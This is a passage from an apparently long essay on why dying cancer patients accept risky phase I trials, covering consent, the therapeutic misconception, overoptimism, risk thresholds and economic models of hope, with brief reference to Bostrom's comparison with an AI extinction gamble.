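Phase I volunteers also seem to differ from other cancer patients in what they want. Relias Media's *Phase 1 oncology trial patients don't ask for palliative care* describes interviews with 69 phase I participants and 297 patients having ordinary cancer treatment. The trial patients reported more severe symptoms but were less likely to say they needed the kind of help a hospice provides, such as a counsellor or a visiting nurse. This may partly be because the trial already supplies some of that help. Patients in the Belgian interviews felt safer because they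 could reach the trial staff at any hour. People who think of themselves as still fighting the disease may also be more likely to join a trial and less likely to ask for a hospice nurse.

A rough calculation shows how much the selection could matter. If 90% of the 197 people who enrolled in Toronto would have accepted a 10% risk of death, as Agrawal's volunteers said they would, and none of the 96 who refused would have, then about 60% of the people who faced the choice would accept the risk. The true share would be higher if some refusers would also have accepted it, which seems likely given how few of them mentioned side effects, and lower if the volunteers were exaggerating. The calculation covers only people whose doctors thought them fit enough to refer. These studies give no figure for the much larger group of dying people who never reach a phase I clinic.

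The surveys show that many dying people would take a serious risk, but they can't show that dying people in general seek risk. Bostrom's comparison could hold even if some don't, but it does require the volunteers' attitude to be reasonable. A common objection is that people in their position can't think reasonably about the choice.

### Whether desperate patients can choose freely

In *Palliative Care and the Ethics of Research* (2015), the palliative care doctor Ira Byock calls people with advanced, incurable cancer highly vulnerable. They are in pain, tired and anxious, and he thinks their understandable tendency to "grasp at any chance for survival, however tenuous" leaves them open to influence. If he is right, a volunteer's consent is weak evidence that the gamble is a good one, since the same patient might have consented to almost anything.

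The usual reply is that having only bad options is different from being unable to choose between them. Someone with a burst appendix has no acceptable alternative to surgery, yet nobody thinks this invalidates their consent. If it did, Bostrom's heart patient could not consent to a bypass, and hardly anyone with a fatal illness could consent to treatment. A choice is involuntary when another person threatens or deceives the patient, or when the patient's mind is too disordered to weigh the options. Having a fatal cancer does not by itself meet any of these conditions. It changes what the patient has to lose, and a sensible person takes that into account.

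Agrawal and colleagues' interviews fit this reply fairly well. About three quarters of the volunteers said they felt moderate or strong pressure to enrol because their cancer was growing, but only 9% felt that much pressure from their families and 7% from the trial doctors.

Ho and colleagues found it surprising that 19% of eligible patients declined, because doctors often describe these patients as desperate and willing to try anything. A third of those who faced the choice at the clinic refused, so desperation had not left patients in general unable to refuse, though it could still have overwhelmed some of the other two thirds. But in the Dutch survey, patients in worse health had more unresolved doubts about the decision, which is not what one would expect if the sickest people accepted whatever was offered.

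Researchers can measure the effect of distress on thinking, at least crudely. Sommerlatte, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, interviewed 56 patients at two German hospitals who had consented to treatment but not yet begun it. The patients were facing treatment decisions generally and were not phase I volunteers. They scored an average of 3.3 out of 6 for understanding the medical information and 4.8 out of 8 for reasoning about it. Of the 48 who completed a questionnaire on mood, 52% had significant anxiety and 58% had significant symptoms of depression.

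The anxious and depressed patients did not score significantly worse on understanding or reasoning, but anxiety and depression were strongly linked to feeling torn about the decision. With so few patients, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect on thinking. The test also has no pass mark, so a low score doesn't prove that anyone was unfit to decide. The interviewers did note many gaps in patients' knowledge. Many patients didn't know whether their cancer was curable, and hardly any mentioned treating the symptoms alone as an option.

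Extreme circumstances can impair a choice. *Clinical research for life-threatening illnesses requiring emergency hospitalisation* (Lawrence, Ssali and colleagues, 2023) reviews 22 papers on patients recruited into research during emergencies such as heart attacks and severe bleeding, or on relatives who decided for them. Pain, fear, strong painkillers and haste all made it harder to take in information or ask questions. A phase I patient usually has more time to decide. In Toronto, even the patients who started promptly did so a median of 2.4 weeks after their first visit, and ten others delayed their start because they wanted time to think.

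Byock's worry is more convincing where it concerns influence by other people. Some of the Belgian health workers thought that patients could feel pressed to take part when their own oncologist suggested it, and a patient who trusts the doctor completely may take a suggestion as a prescription. Doctors can also narrow the choice by not mentioning alternatives. The ASCO Post reports on recorded consent discussions between 101 patients and 29 oncologists at three American institutions. The lead investigators raised alternatives to the trial in 47% of the conversations, but mentioned palliative care in 1.1% and hospice in 2.3%. Agrawal and colleagues found that most patients have heard of hospice, but hearing of it is different from having a doctor present it as a serious option. A patient who enrols after such a conversation has not been coerced, but has chosen from fewer options than the illness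 left open.

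## What patients misunderstand about trials

A patient can choose freely and still misunderstand the choice. In the early 1980s, while studying informed consent in psychiatric research, Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz found in interviews that even educated participants expected researchers to give them whichever treatment suited them best. They called this mistake the therapeutic misconception. Lidz and Appelbaum later described it in *The therapeutic misconception* as a failure to appreciate how the requirements of research differ from those of ordinary treatment. A doctor chooses what is best for the patient, while a researcher follows a protocol written to answer a question.

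Appelbaum retold one of the interviews in a 2021 lecture summarized in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*. A college-educated 25-year-old woman had joined a study comparing two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. Without prompting, she explained that there were three groups, that assignment was random, and that neither patients nor doctors would know who was taking what. When the interviewer asked how the researchers would choose her own medication, she said she had no idea, but "I hope it isn't by chance", and she supposed that each person would get the medication he or she needed. She could define "random" but decided that her study didn't assign treatment that way.

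A clearer consent form probably wouldn't have helped her much, since she already had the facts and didn't apply them to herself. Other participants lacked the facts. In 1987 the group published a survey of 88 people in psychiatric studies. Sixty percent didn't know that chance would decide their treatment, half believed doctors would adjust the dose to their needs, and 44% didn't realize they might get a placebo.

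In 2004, Appelbaum and his colleagues reported that the misconception was common in trials for all kinds of conditions, not just among psychiatric patients, in whom some researchers had said it should be expected. In 2012 they tested a ten-item questionnaire on people in trials at four academic medical centres, and about half showed some form of the misconception. The most common form, at 35%, was the belief that a researcher's most important task is to help participants.

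Appelbaum thinks researchers rarely deceive anyone on purpose but do choose hopeful words. He mentions trials with acronyms such as BEST, MAGIC and MIRACL, and investigators who avoid the word "experiment" when inviting people to join a trial.

### Three mistakes about the same trial

People often use "therapeutic misconception" for any over-hopeful belief about a trial. In *Misunderstanding in Clinical Research*, Horng and Grady (2003) distinguished these beliefs using three hypothetical patients with advanced colon cancer who want to join the same phase I trial. In the example, earlier trials suggest a 5% chance of benefit.

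Mark, a retired engineer, believes that the trial is meant to find out how well the drug will shrink his tumour, and that the research doctors have his best interests in mind. He has the therapeutic misconception. An ordinary oncologist could adjust his dose to suit him, but the trial's doctors must follow its dose-escalation plan.

Susan, a journalist, knows that the trial is meant to find the highest safe dose. She has considered that she might get too little of the drug to help her, or enough to make her very ill. But she calls the trial low-risk and puts her chance of benefit at about 30%. Horng and Grady call her error therapeutic misestimation, which means misjudging the chance of benefit or harm from taking part.

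Thomas, a painter, understands both the trial's purpose and the odds, and hopes to be "one of the 5%". Horng and Grady see nothing wrong with this, since a person can hope for an unlikely outcome while knowing it is unlikely.

Thomas would be mistaken to think he was more likely than the other patients to be in the 5%. Psychologists call this unrealistic optimism, and patients can have it even when they correctly understand everything the doctor has said. Lynn Jansen and colleagues surveyed patients in early cancer trials in the New York area for *Unrealistic Optimism in Early-Phase Oncology Trials*. They questioned 72 people and found the bias on three of five questions, according to OncLive's *Excessive Optimism Plagues Early Cancer Studies* (2011). About 60% showed it when asked whether the trial drugs would control their cancer. The ASCO Post's *Unrealistic Optimism Poses Ethical Challenges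 May Affect Informed Consent Process* reports that most participants said they understood that the trial's purpose was to gain knowledge and not to treat them.

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of survey measures bias at all. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, argue that people with no bias can produce the same pattern of answers. Suppose that a side effect strikes one patient in ten, and that every patient somehow knows who will get it. Nine out of ten will then correctly rate their own risk as below average. When Harris and colleagues controlled for such artefacts in five studies of ordinary life events, they found no remaining optimism.

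This artefact is a serious problem for questions about harm, but less so for Jansen's question about controlling the cancer. Few phase I patients respond, so if everyone knew their own fate, most would rate their chances as worse than average, and the artefact would make patients look pessimistic. A more practical problem is that some patients do have better odds than others in the same trial, even though the group as a whole can't be above its own average. On the National Cancer Institute's figures, an ovarian cancer patient would be right to expect to do better than the pancreatic cancer patients in her trial.

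Horng and Grady rank these errors by how much they damage consent. They consider the misconception rarely tolerable, because a person who mistakes research for care is agreeing to something other than what is offered. They consider misestimation sometimes tolerable, depending on its size and what is at stake for the patient. For example, a cellist who thinks a drug carries a 10% chance of hearing loss, when the chance is 90%, has not made a meaningful choice. They consider hope always tolerable. Others doubt that the categories are so separate, and *Therapeutic Misperceptions in Early-Phase Cancer Trials* proposes replacing them with a single continuum.

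For judging a gamble, the ranking should probably be reversed, because whether a risk is worth taking depends on the odds and the stakes, and hardly at all on what the organizers hope to learn. If Mark thought the trial existed for his benefit but put his chances at 5%, he would be judging the gamble by its real odds. Susan understands research well but thinks her chances are six times better than they are. Her consent may be valid, but her decision is little evidence of whether dying people should accept long odds or, by extension, whether anyone should accept an extinction gamble, where there are no past attempts to correct an optimist's estimate.

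### How many patients get it wrong

Pentz, White and colleagues measured the errors separately in 95 phase I patients (*Therapeutic Misconception, Misestimation and Optimism in Subjects Enrolled in Phase I Trials*, 2012). About 68% had the misconception and 94% misestimated their chances. The researchers classed 55% of patients as optimists and 38% as pessimists, so more than a third of the group must have misestimated their chances without being optimists.

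Patients don't seem to notice when they misunderstand a trial. *Perceptions of cancer patients and their physicians involved in phase I trials*, an early survey of phase I volunteers, found that 93% said they understood all or most of what the staff had told them, but only 33% could state the purpose of the trial.

Patients are also much more hopeful than their doctors. *Impact of quality of life on patient expectations* reports a survey of 30 people entering phase I trials, along with their physicians and research nurses. On average, the patients expected a 59.8% chance of benefit, and the physicians expected 23.8%. Even the physicians were optimistic, since their figure is about twice the response rate in the National Cancer Institute's trials. The patients also expected more side effects than the physicians did, so they seem to have overestimated the drug's harms as well as its benefits.

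HealthDay's *Lowering Expectations in Early Research* describes a larger survey in which researchers asked 260 phase I patients about their chance of having the cancer controlled. Nearly a quarter put it at 50%. Expectations were higher among patients who felt better, had stronger religious faith, were more willing to gamble with money, or did slightly worse on a question about the meaning of a statistical statement. Only the last of these traits looks like a misunderstanding.

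Talking to the trial team doesn't reliably lower patients' expectations. Before meeting the trial doctors at the Royal Marsden, 43% of Dolly and colleagues' patients expected their tumour to shrink, and afterwards 47% did. The doctors had given conservative estimates of benefit, according to ecancer's *Expectations may not match reality among cancer patients*. Willingness to join a trial also rose, from 72% to 84%. Perhaps patients took the invitation itself as good news, despite the doctors' estimates.

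### Hope that sounds like a forecast

All of these numbers rest on the assumption that a patient who says "60%" is making a prediction. Kevin Weinfurt, a psychologist at Duke University, has argued for years that this is often untrue. He told Duke Health that high expectations are not always a clear sign of poor understanding. A patient may hear a pessimistic figure from one doctor and encouragement from another, and repeat whichever they prefer. A patient who says "I'm going to beat this" may be making a promise to a spouse or trying to get through the week.

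Weinfurt and his colleagues tested the idea with an experiment on question wording, described in The ASCO Post's *Patient Expectations of Benefit in Early-phase Trials*. They randomly assigned 171 patients, two thirds in phase I trials and the rest in phase II, to three groups. The first group rated their confidence, from 0 to 100%, that the therapy would control their cancer. The second estimated how many people out of 100 in the study would have their cancer controlled. The third answered the confidence question, discussed their answer with the interviewer, and then answered the question about 100 people.

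Patients asked about their personal confidence answered 64% on average, while those asked about people out of 100 answered 43% for the same trials. Thirty-four percent of the confidence group answered exactly 50, which often means "I don't know". Patients with a more optimistic general outlook gave higher figures for confidence, but not for people out of 100. This is roughly what one would expect if people tend to express an attitude when asked about their confidence.

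But Weinfurt's explanation accounts for only part of the error. Patients who thought in terms of 100 people still expected 43 to benefit, several times the real rate, and those who gave higher answers tended to know less about research. The investigators had also predicted that patients who first discussed their own hopes would give a more realistic figure for the group. Those patients averaged 52%, slightly higher than patients who went straight to the question about 100 people, though the difference could have been chance.

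Some of the remaining gap may come from the word "control". A patient whose cancer stops growing for four months may fairly say that the drug controlled it, but response rates count only objective responses, meaning measured shrinkage. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

In an earlier study, Weinfurt and colleagues asked 45 early-trial patients to justify their estimates, and 27 used the word "hope" or "optimism". Pentz and colleagues similarly concluded that their 95 patients did not usually mean their estimates as reports of fact. In Fox News' *Cancer trial participants may have misconceptions*, a Reuters Health story, Pentz said that patients may describe the risks and benefits in a way that keeps them hopeful. Her team has since found strong evidence that the method matters. Using an interview that allowed for patients and researchers reading the same question differently, they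 found the therapeutic misconception in 12% of a similar group of phase I patients, compared with 68% in their earlier study.

A patient asked for the "purpose" of a trial may well answer with their own reason for joining it. *Clinical features of Parkinson's disease patients are associated with therapeutic misconception* (Reijula, Pietilä and colleagues, 2017) reports something similar among 681 members of a Finnish patients' association. Of these, 94% agreed that the essential goal of trials is to find better treatment for future patients. Yet 78% did not reject the statement that trials usually aim primarily at the best medication for the participants, though that figure includes people who answered "cannot say". Many of them may have thought that a trial does both, which is a vaguer mistake than Mark's.

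The 12% figure deserves more weight than the 68%, because the later interview was designed to remove a known source of error. The evidence for misestimation is firmer, since patients misestimate even when they are asked plainly about other people. So most phase I patients probably know, more or less, that they are in an experiment, and most overestimate its chance of helping them.

### Explaining the science first

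If the misconception brings patients into trials, correcting it should drive them away, as investigators have long worried. Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Reducing therapeutic misconception*. They asked 154 patients with heart disease, cancer, diabetes, high blood pressure or depression to consider a hypothetical trial for their own illness.

Everyone watched a narrated consent presentation. Half of the patients, chosen at random, first watched a 12-minute slideshow explaining that researchers run a trial because they don't know which treatment is better. It also explained why researchers assign treatments at random, limit doses and extra medicines, and keep patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Patients were told explicitly that these practices serve the quality of the science and do nothing for participants' care.

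The patients who saw the slideshow averaged 24.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, where a higher score means more misconception, and the others averaged 30.9. (The paper's abstract gives 26.4 for the first group, but the stated difference of six points fits 24.9.) Six points is equivalent to getting two or three more of the ten items right. The slideshow helped patients at every level of education, though those with less schooling had more misconceptions to begin with.

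When asked whether they would join if they had to decide at once, 52% of the slideshow group and 56% of the others said yes. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a large effect. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the slideshow's effect between a fall of about 20 percentage points and a rise of about 11, so the trial doesn't quite rule out a loss of a third of the volunteers.

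Christopher and colleagues also made a more informative comparison, between the patients who would join and those who wouldn't, whatever they had watched. Their average misconception scores were almost the same, at 27.9 and 27.8. If confusion about the purpose of research made people volunteer, the volunteers should have scored clearly higher. Among the Finnish Parkinson's patients, misconception and willingness were linked, but only very weakly, with a correlation of 0.16.

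The patients in the 2017 experiment had nothing at stake, only 30 of them had cancer, and none of them considered a phase I trial. The slideshow corrected beliefs about the purpose of trials but not about their odds, so it addressed Mark's error but not Susan's.

### When expecting a benefit is reasonable

Appelbaum's group developed the idea of the therapeutic misconception in placebo-controlled trials, and ethicists later applied it to phase I trials whose drugs hardly ever worked. Heynemann and colleagues argue that both trials and hospitals have since changed enough to blur the line between research and treatment that the concept depends on. Response rates have risen, and some new designs adjust the dose based on tumour response as well as side effects. A patient who says such a trial is partly meant to find out whether the drug shrinks tumours is correct.

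Hospitals and professional bodies also encourage patients to see trials as care. The US National Comprehensive Cancer Network, whose guidelines many oncologists follow, states that the best management for any cancer patient is in a clinical trial. A large Australian cancer centre uses the slogan "Clinical Trial Care is Good Care". Doctors may believe this themselves, so it seems unfair to call patients confused for agreeing with them. When investigators at one US centre asked the ethics board to admit patients who didn't meet a phase I trial's entry rules, their most common reason was to let the patient benefit from treatment.

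Heynemann and colleagues think these changes have mixed effects, since a trial that looks more like care is also easier to mistake for it. The changes make some expectation of benefit reasonable, but not an expectation of 60%, except in rare trials like larotrectinib's. They do little for someone taking an untested single drug at the lowest dose.

### What survives accurate beliefs

It is unclear how many volunteers would still join if they knew the odds, but there is a hint that the odds matter to them. In a survey of 328 patients whose doctors had offered them a phase I trial, those who joined were more optimistic about the treatment than those who declined. This may be partly because people become more optimistic to justify a decision they have already made, but it would be strange if optimism had no influence on the choice.

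In *Unrealistic Optimism*, published in ASCO Connection, an oncologist gives a reason to think accurate odds wouldn't change much. He compares joining a trial to Pascal's wager, because a patient who joins and doesn't respond has lost nothing that wasn't already lost, while one who stays out gives up a small but real chance of a great benefit. This understates the risk, because a dying patient can still lose some of the remaining months or their quality, though one can put numbers on these stakes.

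Suppose a patient has ten months to live, about the median in the Asian phase I studies. If the drug has a chance *r* of killing the patient at once, joining shortens the patient's life by 10 × *r* months on average. If it has a chance *p* of helping, and helping means *G* extra months, joining adds *p* × *G* months on average. The patient breaks even when *G* = 10 × *r* / *p*. The table gives that figure for a 0.67% risk of death, the rate that investigators recorded in the NCI's trials, and for a 10% risk, which more than nine in ten of Agrawal's volunteers said they would accept.

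| Chance that the drug helps | Extra life needed at a 0.67% risk of death | Extra life needed at a 10% risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, as patients tend to expect | 3 days | 1.7 months |
| 12%, the NCI response rate | 17 days | 8 months |
| 1.2%, the chance of getting a drug and dose later approved | 5.6 months | 7 years |

The calculation counts only length of life, and including side effects and days in hospital would raise every figure. It also assumes that tumour shrinkage extends life, which it may not. Even so, it separates two kinds of acceptance that the surveys combine. Joining a real phase I trial can make sense at a 12% chance of benefit, because a response that adds a few weeks is enough to outweigh the small risk of death. A volunteer who learned the true odds would have little reason to withdraw because of the risk of death, and would be more likely to hesitate over the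 lost time.

A 10% risk of death is well worth accepting at the odds of response patients tend to imagine. If the chance of a response is 12%, the decision is a close call, because a response would have to add eight months of life to make up for the risk. If the chance is 1.2%, a response would have to add years. Many of Agrawal's volunteers would presumably still accept, out of hope or because they care more about a small chance of a large benefit than about the average outcome, but their answers can't show that the gamble is a good one at its true odds.

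Misunderstanding doesn't fully explain why patients accept risky trials. The Parkinson's patients in Reijula and colleagues' study misunderstood research at least as much as the cancer patients did, yet three quarters of them said they would refuse a trial with a significant risk of severe side effects. These patients had much more to lose, because people with Parkinson's disease usually have years left to live.

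## How a short life expectancy changes the value of a gamble

The same risk can be foolish for one patient and sensible for another simply because the second has less life left to lose.

### The acceptable-risk threshold

Let L₀ be the number of years a person can expect to live if they refuse the gamble, and L₁ the number they can expect if it succeeds. Suppose that the gamble either kills the person at once, with probability *r*, or succeeds. Someone who accepts can expect (1 − *r*) × L₁ years on average, because immediate death adds nothing. Someone who refuses can expect L₀. Accepting gives the longer expected life when

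(1 − *r*) × L₁ > L₀, or equivalently *r* < 1 − L₀/L₁.

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the acceptable-risk threshold, the chance of immediate death below which the gamble raises life expectancy.

A patient with six months left who could live five years if a treatment works can accept up to a 90% risk of immediate death (1 − 0.5/5) without lowering their life expectancy. At that risk, nine patients in ten would die at once and the tenth would live five years, an average of six months each. For a healthy person with 40 years left who could gain the same four and a half years, the threshold is only about 10% (1 − 40/44.5), because they would be risking 40 years instead of half a year.

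The threshold depends only on the ratio of L₀ to L₁. A person with 40 years left would also have a threshold of 90% if success offered 400 years, which is why Bostrom's argument about AI depends so heavily on how long a superintelligence could make people live. A new standard drug that gave the dying patient two years without any gamble would lower the threshold from 90% to 60%, even though neither the patient's character nor the experimental treatment had changed.

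Many treatments, like most phase I drugs, may also leave the patient's life expectancy unchanged. In that case the break-even rule for phase I trials applies, and a treatment that works with probability *p* raises expected life when the risk of death *r* is less than *p* × (L₁ − L₀)/L₀. For the patient with six months left, the fraction equals 9, so a drug could be almost nine times as likely to kill as to help and still be worth taking. The healthy person would need a drug about nine times as likely to help as to kill. With only a 1.2% chance of gaining the four and a half years, the patient could accept a risk of death of nearly 11%, about the level that Agrawal's volunteers said they would tolerate.

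A person doesn't need a taste for risk to make these choices. Economists call a person risk-neutral if only the average outcome matters to them, risk-averse if they would accept a somewhat lower average in return for certainty, and risk-seeking if they prefer a gamble to a sure thing with the same average. The 90% and 10% thresholds apply to a risk-neutral person who values every year equally. The table also includes a person who values each future year about 3% less for every year of delay, and a risk-averse person who would take a guaranteed two and a half years over an even chance of ten years or immediate death.

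| How the person values years | Threshold with six months left and five years if it works | Threshold with 40 years left and 44.5 if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 90% | 10% |
| Distant years count less | 89% | 5% |
| Risk-averse | 68% | 5% |

Discounting halves the healthy person's threshold because the extra years would arrive four decades from now, but it hardly changes the patient's because the gain would begin within months. Risk aversion lowers the patient's threshold considerably, but 68% is still a risk that would horrify most healthy people. A cautious person in the patient's position would accept that risk, though a doctor might conclude that illness had made the patient reckless.

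Researchers can also ask people for their thresholds directly. *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* describes the standard gamble, in which an interviewer asks what risk of immediate death a participant would accept in return for perfect health, and worsens the odds step by step until the participant prefers the sure option. In *Patient Perspectives of Quality Compared to Quantity of Life Regarding Orbital Exenteration*, patients said what risk they would take to avoid an operation that removes the eye and the tissue around it. The average was 40.6%, but seven patients would accept no risk and another seven would accept 90%. The question concerned disfigurement rather than a short life, but patients with only months to live are unlikely to agree either. The formula gives the risk at which a gamble stops lengthening life on average, but individuals may reasonably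 refuse much smaller risks or accept larger ones.

### What the patient has already lost

According to several theories, dying patients have a further reason to gamble, beyond the arithmetic. In *Treatment Choices by Seriously Ill Patients*, Gaskin, Kong and colleagues (1998) tried to explain why people with life-threatening conditions often choose expensive and dangerous treatments, even though most patients are risk-averse. Their explanation uses quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, in which a year in poor health counts for less than a year in good health. They define a patient's relative health stock as the QALYs expected after a diagnosis divided by those expected before it. They predict that as this ratio falls, a risk-averse patient will begin to behave like a risk-seeking one.

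Suppose two patients can each expect one more QALY. One is 50 and could have expected 25 before her diagnosis, so her relative health stock is 4%. The other is 85 and could have expected four, so his is 25%. If the same treatment offers both the same extra time, their acceptable-risk thresholds are equal, but on the health stock model she should gamble more readily because she has lost a larger share of her expected QALYs.

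*An exploration of relative health stock in advanced cancer patients* (2004) tested the model on 328 people whose doctors had offered them a place in a phase I trial. The patients estimated their own relative health stock and the trial's likely benefits and harms. After adjusting for current quality of life, the odds of joining were 16% lower for each ten-percentage-point increase in stock (95% confidence interval 3% to 28%). If a patient with a stock of 10% had a 50% chance of joining, a similar patient with a stock of 60% would have about a 30% chance.

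This is unusually direct evidence because the patients had been offered a real trial, but it doesn't show that the health stock model is right in detail. Patients who have lost the largest share of their health will usually also have the least time left, so the plain threshold would predict much the same result. The patients also judged their own losses, and someone who has just agreed to take an experimental drug has a motive to describe their situation as desperate.

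Rasiel, Weinfurt and Schulman offer a more psychological account in *Can Prospect Theory Explain Risk-Seeking Behavior by Terminally Ill Patients?* (2005). The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised prospect theory to describe how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they tend to be cautious about gains and to take risks to avoid losses. Rasiel and colleagues argue that a patient's choice of treatment depends heavily on the state of health the patient uses as the reference point, and that this reference point may take time to adjust after bad news.

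Suppose a woman who expected another 20 years learns that she has six months. A standard drug would give her two years for certain. An experimental drug has a one-in-ten chance of restoring the 20 years and otherwise kills her at once, so it also averages two years. If she still measures her life against the 20 years she expected, both options are losses. The standard drug would mean a certain loss of 18 years. According to prospect theory, losing 20 years feels only slightly worse than losing 18, so she may choose the experimental drug for its chance of losing nothing. If she has accepted six months as her starting point, the standard drug quadruples her time, and she will probably take it.

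On this account, willingness to gamble should be strongest just after the diagnosis and fade as the patient gets used to it. The acceptable-risk threshold instead rises as the remaining months run out. The threshold also gives a reason for accepting the gamble that is as good next month as it is today, whereas prospect theory only describes how people choose. If the woman would turn down the experimental drug once she had adjusted to her diagnosis, her first decision is poor evidence that the drug was worth taking.

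### Money that is worth less to the dead

Dying patients also spend a great deal on treatment. In *Patients Value Metastatic Cancer Therapy More Highly Than Is Typically Shown* (2012), Seabury, Goldman and colleagues inferred from terminally ill patients' treatment choices that the patients valued metastatic cancer drugs at an average of 23 times their cost.

In *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, the economists Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) write that a person with a fatal disease may rationally spend almost everything for a small chance of a cure. They call the reason the "dead-anyway" effect. Money is usually worth more to a living person than to a dead one, so someone who will very probably die soon gives up little by spending it.

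Pratt and Zeckhauser illustrate the effect with a puzzle about Russian roulette from Kahneman and Tversky. People typically think removing the only bullet from a six-chamber gun is worth more than reducing four bullets to three. Pratt and Zeckhauser reply that a rational player should pay more in the four-bullet case, because the three remaining bullets leave an even chance of dying, in which case the money would be worth less to the player.

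In their worked example, a dollar is worth five times as much to a living person as to a dead one. A person almost certain to die would therefore pay about five times as much for a tiny improvement in the odds of survival as a person almost certain to live. Larger improvements bring in an opposing effect, which they call the "high-payment" effect. Each dollar a patient spends makes the remaining dollars more valuable, so the patient soon reaches the most he or she is willing to pay. Which effect is larger depends on the size of the initial risk and how much of it the payment removes.

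Breyer and Felder (2002), in *The Dead-Anyway Effect Revis(it)ed*, show that Pratt and Zeckhauser's explanation depends on assuming that people can't use annuities and life insurance to move money between the case in which they live and the case in which they die. With perfect insurance markets and no heirs to provide for, a risk-averse person still pays more for survival when the danger is greater, but the reason is that annuities pay survivors more when fewer people survive. If the person cares about heirs and would lose much of their wealth at death, such as future earnings, the effect can reverse. A parent with a young family and few savings might then pay less for a small added chance of survival as death became more likely, to leave more behind. Breyer and Felder add that the surveys are inconclusive. In one, people mostly offered more for a given reduction in risk when their starting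 risk was small, which is the opposite of a dead-anyway effect.

The dead-anyway effect concerns money, so it applies to dangerous treatment only by analogy. The patient stakes remaining months instead of dollars, and gives up little by doing so because the disease will soon take those months anyway. This analogy adds nothing to the acceptable-risk threshold. The effect is more useful for thinking about decisions made for other people. Pratt and Zeckhauser think a government should exclude it when setting a health budget, because a dying person spends money that has lost most of its value to him or her, while a government spends money that living people could use.

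### Hopeful gambles and safe bets

All these explanations are compatible with patients who dislike risk, or who wouldn't seek it out if they saw their situation clearly. In 2012, Darius Lakdawalla, a health economist at the University of Southern California, and his colleagues made a stronger claim. They compared "hopeful gambles", which offer a chance of a large gain in survival, with "safe bets", which offer about the same average survival but less chance of a large gain. According to The Value Initiative, a group that studies how to value treatments, 77% of the cancer patients in the team's survey preferred the gamble. The patients had melanoma, breast cancer or other solid tumours. The Oncology Nurse's *Risky Oncology Treatments With Larger Rewards Preferred by Patients* reports that the survey covered 150 patients, all having treatment, and that the safe bet would keep them alive for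 18 months and no longer.

Because the averages are similar, the acceptable-risk threshold can't account for the preference. A risk-neutral person would be roughly indifferent between the two, and a risk-averse one would choose the safe bet. Lakdawalla and colleagues therefore treat hope as something patients value in itself. They suggest that the bodies that choose which drugs to fund should either count that value or accept a higher price for treatments near the end of life. *Issues in Cancer Care* (2012), a brief from the Schaeffer Center, where Lakdawalla works, explains the result by saying that such patients "may have less to lose". But having less to lose makes it sensible to accept a risk for a better average. It doesn't explain why anyone would prefer the riskier of two treatments with the same average.

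The survey has another plausible reading, which doesn't involve a liking for risk. Patients might refuse a treatment that keeps them alive for 18 months "and no longer" because they don't want to live knowing when they will die, or because they don't believe any doctor could be so exact. Lakdawalla and colleagues acknowledge that real treatments are never this stylized.

Later researchers have not agreed on what the value of hope is. *Incorporating risk preferences of patients in the valuation of immune checkpoint inhibitors*, a review about lung cancer drugs, lists several competing definitions. Some researchers define the value of hope as the chance of surviving for years, and others as a general willingness to take risks. *How Much Is Hope Worth?*, from ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, warns that patients' preferences follow "very diverse patterns". This fits the Toronto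 clinic, where a third of the patients who faced the choice turned the trial down.

### What sick people accept and healthy people imagine

*Attitudes to chemotherapy* (Slevin, Stubbs and colleagues, 1990) compared consecutively recruited cancer patients with a matched control group of people without cancer, and with cancer specialists, general practitioners and cancer nurses. Everyone said how large a benefit would make chemotherapy worth its side effects. The median patient would accept it for a 1% chance of cure, while the median person in the control group wanted a 50% chance.

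Krammer and Heinzerling (2014), in *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, asked 30 melanoma patients, 30 healthy people and 30 physicians at or near a German university hospital to read the same case and put themselves in the place of someone with advanced melanoma.

| Choice | Patients | Healthy people | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept side effects for a 1% chance of longer survival | 24% | 10% | 7% |
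| Prefer 16 weeks with moderate side effects to 8 weeks with mild ones | 44% | 26% | 17% |
| Accept any side effects, however severe, if survival improves | 38% | 17% | 3% |
| Prefer three months on chemotherapy to three months free of symptoms | almost a third | 4% | 10% |

The groups are small, but the patients were the most willing to accept treatment in every row. They were much less willing than Slevin's patients, at least half of whom would take chemotherapy for a 1% chance of a cure. Part of the reason may be that Krammer and Heinzerling asked only about longer survival, not a cure.

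Patients accept more than healthy people do, as their shorter life expectancy would predict. But the formula can't explain the gap in Krammer and Heinzerling's survey. The healthy people were imagining the same illness, with the same few weeks or months at stake, so L₀ and L₁ were the same for everyone. Perhaps healthy people fail to imagine how little time they would have left and answer as if they were risking decades, or perhaps serious illness changes what people want. The last row of the table somewhat favours the second explanation, because some patients chose chemotherapy even though it offered no extra time in that question. They may have wanted to be having treatment, like the Belgian trial patients who valued having something left to try.

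Krammer and Heinzerling also found that older patients were less willing to accept any side effects for longer survival. The health stock model would predict this, because an older person has usually lost fewer expected years. But with 30 patients, a correlation of −0.29 could easily be due to chance. Older people may also be less willing because they expect to tolerate the drugs less well.

Newer studies often use discrete choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between pairs of imaginary treatments and researchers estimate how much weight they give each feature. In *Patient and General Population Preferences Regarding the Benefits and Harms of Treatment*, an extra year of survival carried twice as much weight for men with metastatic prostate cancer as for men in the general population (1.20 against 0.59). The true difference may be smaller, because weights also come out higher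 when people answer more consistently, and the patients, who spent about twice as long on the questionnaire, may have done so. In *Patient preferences for pancreatic cancer treatment (PERSEUS)*, patients with early and late disease strongly preferred treatment to supportive care on average, but some minded a higher risk of side effects much more than others. *Population Preferences for Treatment in Life-Limiting Illness* cites one study that sorted cancer patients into three groups. One favoured palliative care, one favoured longer life, and one would trade length of life against quality.

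These experiments measure how much people want more life. To learn whether people would prefer a gamble to a sure thing with the same average, researchers have to offer them gambles.

### Gambles over years of life

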